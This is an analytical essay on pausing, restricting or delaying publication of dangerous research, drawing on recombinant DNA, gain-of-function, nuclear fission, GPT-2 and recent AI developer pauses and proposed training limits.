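In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in mice. Robert Pollack and other scientists feared the altered bacteria might escape and infect laboratory workers, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 a committee he led for the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until an international conference had discussed the hazards.

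No law enforced this moratorium, but it seems to have held. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and little money was yet at stake. The leaders also expected the pause to end soon. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to restart the work.

Participants at the conference matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and each level to a set of precautions. Some precautions were physical, such as hoods and rooms kept at low pressure so that air flowed inwards. Others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also advised against a few experiments whatever the precautions, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

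In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, a large and credible penalty for a university biologist. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including experiments the NIH did not fund. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, though many followed them.

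In 1977, while racing other groups to clone the rat insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified under the rules. The scientists said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The moratorium gave researchers full control. Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories, decided for themselves to stop, and largely wrote the terms on which they started again. Critics objected to this. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda and treated the question as one of laboratory safety, which biologists were best placed to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents reviewed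 them, and the next year it let them proceed under slightly stricter rules.

Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, later said that the scientists' openness had helped them avoid restrictive legislation. That can count for or against them. NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than the biologists had feared. The moratorium therefore shows that researchers can stop together and restart safely, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

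The conditions that made it work are mostly missing in AI. A handful of companies fund the largest models privately, so a threat to withdraw grants would not deter them, and the people who understand the hazard seldom decide whether to proceed. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the weakened bacterium, which let biologists restart soon by making an escape much less dangerous.

### Dangerous pathogens

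Biologists had much less control over a later class of risky experiments. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful is often called gain-of-function research. Its supporters say it helps them recognise dangerous strains in nature, and its opponents say one laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

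In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in some of their research, which lasted about a year. They ended it once they judged that governments had reviewed the risks, but many outside the field disagreed. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review such proposals before funding them.

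The White House replaced that system in May 2024 with a policy covering many more agents and every federal funding agency. It divided risky work into two categories: research whose results others could misuse, and research that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A scientist's part in the decision would be limited to making the first assessment of her own proposal. Her institution would check that assessment, and the government would have to approve work in the second category before it began.

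That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer.

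Over half a century, decisions about limits on research had moved from the scientists who ran the experiments to the president. The rules still worked mainly through federal funding, much as before, which left a gap for research the government does not fund. The order asked for a strategy to address that gap, including proposals for legislation where existing powers fell short.

### Europe's exemption for research

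The European Union could regulate privately funded AI research directly, but has mostly chosen not to. Its AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act's preamble gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint".

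A university team in Paris could therefore study how well models find security holes without meeting the Act's requirements, provided it used the result only for research. A company would lose the first exemption once it used the model in a product. The duty to assess systemic risk covers risks that arise during development, but it applies to developers that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. A company that trained such a model and kept it for its own research might have far fewer obligations.

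The research exemption protects researchers from the state but doesn't change developers' incentives. A cautious developer can still choose to stop, but it has no assurance that a rival will do the same. Developers also increasingly use new models internally to build the next ones, so a rule that applies only once a model reaches the market may come too late for the risks that worry them most.

### Developers that hold back alone

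In its safety framework, Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's research its own models now did. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* quotes the post as favouring an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. But Anthropic wanted any slowdown to be coordinated, so that the least cautious developers could not use it to catch up. This is the reasoning in the table, but a company that wanted an excuse to continue would make the same argument.

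In September, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors.

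The delay gives Anthropic time to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. It also let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report carried by Global News. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He calls six weeks very substantial, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), because only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds 6–12 months.

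The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one and the cycle speeds up. If researchers must keep using the old model during the wait, the new one can't immediately start improving its successor, and they have time to examine it. But Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Global News. If a developer produced a new generation every six months, a complete 14-day halt would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, while a halt of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 33–50%. The real effect would be smaller, since research continues with older models. METR, the independent evaluator, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

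The same report records that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence against the idea that every pause lowers a company's share price, because it covers only one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks.

The developer chose the length of both measures and can shorten them. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its safety framework, SB 53 would protect anyone, including its researchers, who reported a breach of the wait. The wait would still bind only Anthropic, and only until the company changed the framework.

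Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first is a problem of coordination. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer matters because the argument from competition assumes that developers would hold back if they were sure the others would too. If Amodei would refuse even then, he values joint restraint less than the argument assumes, and a common rule would override his judgement rather than free him to act on it.

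### A common limit on training

Eight days before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a limit for everybody. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

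log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Lower log-perplexity is better. At 0.99, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 37%, and at 0.70, about 50%.

Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as this number fell, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in a chain of thought; and an upgraded model, at about 0.76, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more jumps between 0.70 and 0.68, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

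He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to the methods for reading a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, widened the idea into a limit on how far AI may surpass people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limit is partly meant to let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals.

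A shared number would let developers see whether others are holding back, which matters to a developer that would do so only if others did. Theoretical results are mixed on whether this visibility helps. In the 2016 race model, danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind cuts safety to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and hidden abilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. The results may differ because only the firms in the newer model have a pace to keep to. If there is an agreement, figures that help a rival to race could also help it to check that others are complying.

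Perplexity is an awkward measure to write into an agreement because developers cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100, a developer that cuts it into 100 tokens reports an error of 1.0 per token, and one that cuts it into 125 reports 0.8. Anthropic would therefore seem closer to any limit. OpenAI staff said that adjusting for this would not be hard, and developers could do it by dividing by characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on the test passages.

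A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this among the measure's faults, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds little difference in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

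Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a developer could easily make the number worse while hardly harming the abilities it cared about. He also thinks limiting models but not the research behind them is a mistake, because better methods would keep accumulating during the pause and the next model would jump ahead once the pause ended. He would prefer to cap computing power. Pachocki's limits do leave findings almost unrestricted. The six researchers could keep improving the Kestrel method as long as no one used it in a model that exceeded the limits.

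The plan also doesn't specify who would enforce it. Reuters found that it includes no particular milestone, no way to measure one and nobody to verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Amodei would put the decision in law, with testing and powers to block a model. Even an agreement between companies may need government support. Amodei writes in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without it. Antitrust law is a likely obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors to produce less.

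### Treaties

A national law does not bind foreign developers, who can score 4 while developers who obey it score 0. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival power. Some campaigners therefore want a treaty.

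One of the most detailed draft treaties came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitored smaller ones. That limit is a hundredth of the size at which SB 53 begins to apply. Members would track advanced chips to check compliance. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A more efficient training method could do both, since it would let someone build a dangerous model with fewer chips.

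The prohibition on research most threatens scientific freedom. It would protect a researcher's right to refuse forbidden work but take away her right to choose it. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits its members to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It allows limits set by law for the general welfare, and preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify, but it would be difficult to draw a narrow enough limit. Efficiency research also makes AI cheaper for hospitals and universities, and research into how models work can help people control them or improve them. Officials would have to judge projects by what they might lead to, and a researcher could not always tell whether her next experiment was legal.

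Rules are also harder to enforce on ideas than on models. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of detecting. A new method may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. The penalty for a secret discovery would therefore have to be enormous to make up for the small chance of detection.

Limits on research can be hard to enforce, as another example from biology shows. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing such weapons but has no inspectors, partly because the same laboratories and skills are used in medicine. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to oversee it as a depositary, and went on to run a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who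 defected.

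## Withholding, delaying or restricting publication

If dangerous research goes ahead, the researchers can still limit what they disclose, when, and to whom. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers can release anything from a bare insight to an easy-to-use tool, with detailed results, code, data and trained models in between.

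Selective release is already common in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers publish a system that others can simply run, and that many leave out the data, model or code needed for a straightforward replication. Researchers' reasons are often practical or commercial. It is harder to decide when danger also justifies withholding work.

### When publication helps attackers

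Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publishing a finding helps people who want to misuse it with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse. In both groups, publication helps only those who would not otherwise have acquired the knowledge and who have the skill to use it.

Suppose 100 criminal groups want the Kestrel method. If 10 would discover it themselves and 50 couldn't follow the paper, publication helps the other 40, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of ability. If the researchers also publish working code, perhaps 30 of those 50 could use the method too, bringing the total helped to 70. Publication can therefore do harm even if the most capable attackers, such as hostile states, could do the research themselves.

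How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many people will start work on a remedy after reading the paper, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread. With software flaws, all three factors usually favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Publication therefore tends to help defenders, provided the software maker has had time to write the patch.

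Many other weaknesses are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys. There is still no vaccine against HIV. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb, but it doesn't help the country protect itself from one. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit.

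AI often does things that otherwise require a person, so Shevlane and Dafoe expect misuse of AI to exploit social habits more than misuse of software flaws does. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, and say that a paper that makes misuse worse might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

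Giving defenders an early start with the Kestrel method would help a great deal with a web browser but very little with a twenty-year-old pump controller. Software makers can patch each hole the method finds, but it will keep finding new ones, and hospitals and factories often run old equipment that nobody updates.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is the right question for someone drafting a rule for the field, but it is less help to a researcher whose rival is about to publish, the problem nuclear physicists faced in 1939.

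### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear secrets since the early 1930s, when he thought of the chain reaction, in which particles from one nucleus break up others. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought the reaction unworkable and the secrecy alien to science, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

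In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that German chemists had split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause at least one more. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promising to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

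The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and after a long argument they asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. Szilard's circle then telegraphed a plan to Joliot's team. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan.

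Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also thought that copies would reach Germany anyway, and an inaccurate American news release had convinced them that the secret was already out. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. German scientists who read it alerted the government Szilard feared, writing to the education ministry and the War Office about uranium.

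The second attempt at secrecy succeeded. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons down. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret but did so when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians think the error mattered less, because at least one German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled the measurement.

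That spring another physicist, Gregory Breit, proposed a committee to review papers before publication. Journal editors sent the committee any fission paper they were unsure about publishing, Breit circulated it to a few colleagues, and they told the editor whether to print it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's history of the bomb project, the arrangement was purely voluntary and very successful. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

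The fall of France in June 1940 did much to change physicists' minds. The committee also had an easier job than Szilard, because it needed only American editors to cooperate, and nearly every important physics paper in the country went to one journal. No journal has that position in AI, where researchers can post papers online without asking an editor.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper on airborne bird flu to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers, to review both. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for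 Research Using Pathogens* notes, but both journals held the papers back.

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which authorised researchers would still have received the full methods. Health laboratories could then have watched for the same mutations in wild birds. But nobody had settled who would authorise the researchers. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries called for full publication. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

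The board said the work now looked less dangerous than it had at first. One member, Ken Berns, gave *One Study, Two Paths* another reason: there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. That left the board to choose between publishing everything and keeping vital information from the countries where the virus was circulating.

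Fouchier had a separate dispute with the Dutch government, which said he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad. He considered the work basic research, which the rules exempted, and said he would never apply, as *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported at the time for CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The penalty could have been six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

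Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether the state could require a licence for a scientific paper. In September 2013 the judges sided with the government and added that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it. The courts never settled the original question, and Fouchier published his paper only after applying for permission.

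### GPT-2

OpenAI borrowed its approach to GPT-2 from computer security. In February 2019, it published a paper about GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI called this a staged release, and it released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

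By then others had published a replica. In August Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They used about $50,000 of cloud computing and adapted the code of Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers had built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. They argued that a delay achieved little if two students could replicate the model, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to release a replica. Other researchers talked him out of it, but the public could download the Brown version anyway.

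OpenAI could withhold GPT-2's weights, but it had published the method. It also could not tell how long its lead would last. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) complain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the experiment, that they were largely unable to find out how other groups' replications were going. Gokaslan and Cohen say they tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators, without success.

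OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. It warned that sophisticated criminals and states would be hard to observe, and said that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Quiet forums don't show that the delay worked, because they would have been just as quiet if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. The Brown release suggests that it wasn't dangerous, since anyone could use Brown's version of the largest model for over two months before OpenAI released its own, with no visible harm. OpenAI did learn from waiting. It gave four research institutions early access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and it used results from the smaller models when deciding whether to release the larger ones.

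Institutions that signed OpenAI's sharing agreement had to submit each of their manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds, though it decided what counted as safety. Google DeepMind's internal reviewers reportedly have broader power to refuse publication.

### A custodian for dangerous details

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* under the kind of arrangement that the flu researchers had lacked. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations had tested the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. The software compares each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. They used AI design tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern as more than 70,000 variants, changing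 the sequences while trying to preserve what the proteins do. They ran the variants through four screening programs, and many got past.

The team told the software makers, who wrote patches before the paper appeared. The patched programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins in this computer study, so it can't show how many of the variants would have been toxic.

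The paper explains the weakness and the repair but leaves out sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds these under managed access. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so it can give an applicant test data without the software that generates new variants. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

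Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and running the scheme. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and if it has to close, custody passes to another trusted organisation. Without that transfer, a bankruptcy could leave the only complete copy without a custodian or with whoever bought the servers.

The arrangement works best against people with moderate skills. Anyone who reads the paper knows that rewritten proteins can evade screening, and an expert could repeat the work with publicly available design tools. An approved applicant could also leak the files, and IBBIS could punish the applicant but not recover the files.

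If Kestrel's developer agreed, a custodian could hold the method's code in the same way and share it with security teams at hospitals and software companies.

### Conference review and what researchers think of it

Conferences can reject a harmful paper, but they often see it too late to keep it secret. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors for a statement of their work's possible effects on society. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, but most machine-learning papers pose little danger, so the low number of rejections isn't evidence of laxity. Many authors post their papers online before the conference decides, so the finding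 stays public even if the paper is rejected and its authors lose some prestige.

Impact statements are weaker still, because authors write them after finishing the work and have an incentive to sound reassuring. The statements may make researchers think about misuse before starting their next project, but that effect is hard to measure. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covers harms along with more routine matters such as statistics and code.

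Researchers seem to want more review than this. In autumn 2019, during the GPT-2 experiment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, which the survey described as serious, informed discussion of the ethics of publishing it. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety.

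Of the same respondents, 84% of those who answered the question said that authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while only 22% said so of the trained model. They were therefore most willing to restrict the model, which a developer can keep on its own servers, and least willing to restrict the description of methods, which cannot be withdrawn once published. OpenAI had also described its methods while withholding the full model, and the Brown students reproduced the model in six months.

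Only 17% of the people whom Zhang and colleagues contacted replied, and academics were more likely to reply than people in industry. The survey also took place before leading companies became secretive. A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew 2,778 responses. About 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority, close to the 68% in 2019, but the survey focused on forecasts and risks, so it can't show whether opinions about publication have changed.

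### The case for openness

Secrecy can keep mistakes from being corrected. German physicists went on believing a false result about carbon partly because nobody published the true one, as Szilard had wanted. In ordinary science, the same secrecy would leave honest researchers building on an error. Vetted outsiders can sometimes check a result in private, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-2, but the developer usually picks them. Shevlane and Dafoe also acknowledge that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold those laboratories to account.

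Some researchers argue that defenders need dangerous models too. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, saying that such language models were not dangerous. When his own team released one later that year, he said that the models did pose dangers, and that this was a reason to publish them. His second argument is better than his first, but it depends on whether defenders can use what they get. Grover's creators used their detector to discard the fake articles it recognised, and found that the rest were harder to detect. A forger with the same detector could do this too. The most important defenders may also need the least help, since large social media companies employ their own AI researchers.

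Restrictions can also be unfair. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that such restrictions may concentrate power in a few wealthy research groups and nations. A vetting committee will more readily trust an applicant from Stanford than one from a small institute it has never heard of. Solaiman and colleagues, who had to negotiate each of their agreements in detail, suggest vetting people once for access to several models, which would at least reduce the paperwork. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

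These are good reasons to distrust a developer that alone decides what to keep secret and for how long. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a short delay approved by someone outside the company. Few institutions in AI could give such approval, and the voluntary schemes so far have depended on one company's generosity or on a war.

### What law could add

Redaction failed in 2012 partly because no agency would distribute the withheld details. Legislation could make one agency the custodian of such details, with a duty to distribute them and the money to do so. It could also set penalties for leaks, let rejected applicants appeal, and name a successor in case the custodian closes. Finally, it could specify who decides whether a piece of work is basic research, which the Dutch courts left unsettled.

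The law could also protect authors' credit. Szilard told US officials that a young physicist who gave up publication was making a sacrifice and should be compensated, perhaps with extra salary. Today, a dated deposit with the custodian would prove who found something first, and public funders could count deposited papers when they award grants. Researchers would then have less reason to rush into print, as Joliot's team did for fear of being overtaken.

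Employees of AI companies need something different, because their employers can block a paper for any reason. A law could require a developer that withholds a paper on safety grounds to show it to an independent reviewer, who would release it, without any trade secrets, if the safety concern proved unfounded. This would give authors a way to challenge unfounded safety claims. Developers could avoid the review by admitting that their reason for withholding the paper was commercial.

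Law could also make some findings safer to publish. When the protein paper appeared, no US law required every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders, so the patches protected the public only where companies chose to use them. If the law required screening, a patch would reach every manufacturer in the country, and researchers could describe the next flaw more freely. Faster security updates for hospitals and power companies would likewise make the Kestrel method safer to publish.

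Direct bans are harder to justify and, in the United States, harder to enact. American courts very rarely let the government forbid publication in advance, as officials found in postwar disputes over nuclear weapons and cryptography. A ban would also not bind laboratories in other countries. Jack Clark, who helped to write OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, has come to worry about giving governments such powers. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), he warns that whatever power governments receive today becomes the minimum they will hold in future, because they hate to give it back.

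An expiry date would address part of that worry. If each restriction lapsed after a year unless the custodian could show that the danger remained, authors would not have to fight for release. The physicists who withheld their fission papers had only Breit's assurance that the papers would appear some day. APS News (2024) describes letters, found in an old box of the journal's files, in which three leading physicists of the 1940s were still debating when to print the papers.

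## How long a withheld method or model stays exclusive

A custodian's promise to keep a finding secret for a year does little good if other people have the finding within four months. Another group may make the same discovery, or learn of it from someone who changes jobs. A rival can also copy the model without knowing the method, by stealing the weights or by distillation (training its own model on the other model's outputs).

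### Independent rediscovery

Suppose Kestrel's developer keeps the method secret while n other groups look for it. Each group finds it at a rate of λ per month, so a group takes 1/λ months on average. The chance that a given group hasn't found the method after t months is e^(−λt), and the chance that none has is e^(−nλt). The average wait for the first rediscovery is therefore 1/(nλ) months.

If five groups would each take 20 months on average, λ is 0.05 and the average wait is 1/(5 × 0.05), or 4 months. If a rule stops three of the groups, the average wait grows to 1/(2 × 0.05), or 10 months. The actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. Software makers who need two months to repair the holes have a 61% chance of finishing before anyone rediscovers the method if five groups are searching, and an 82% chance if two are. If the repairs take a year, the chances are 5% and 30%.

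In the model, all the groups are equally good. Suppose instead that two are quick, averaging 10 months each, and three are slow, averaging 60. The first rediscovery still takes 4 months on average, because the groups' combined rate is 2/10 + 3/60 = 0.25 per month. A rule that stops the three slow groups lengthens the wait to only 5 months, while stopping the two quick ones lengthens it to 20. A law that misses the best foreign laboratory may therefore delay rediscovery very little.

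It also assumes that the groups work independently. If all five are waiting for the same faster chip, and will find the method as soon as they get it, they will all succeed together. The average wait is then 20 months instead of 4, and stopping three of the groups doesn't lengthen it. Real developers probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

The assumption of a constant rate is the least realistic. It implies that a group that has searched for a year is no closer than one that started yesterday. It also ignores what rivals learn when a developer announces that a method works, even without explaining how, which is that the search is worth funding. If the announcement halves each group's average search time from 20 months to 10, the first of five groups will find the method in 2 months on average. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that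 tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first.

The essay gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The Brown students needed about as long for GPT-2. Several developers also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

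OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, but it hid the full chain of thought from users and published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1 came out. R1 roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 computing operations to train, and its speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as high.

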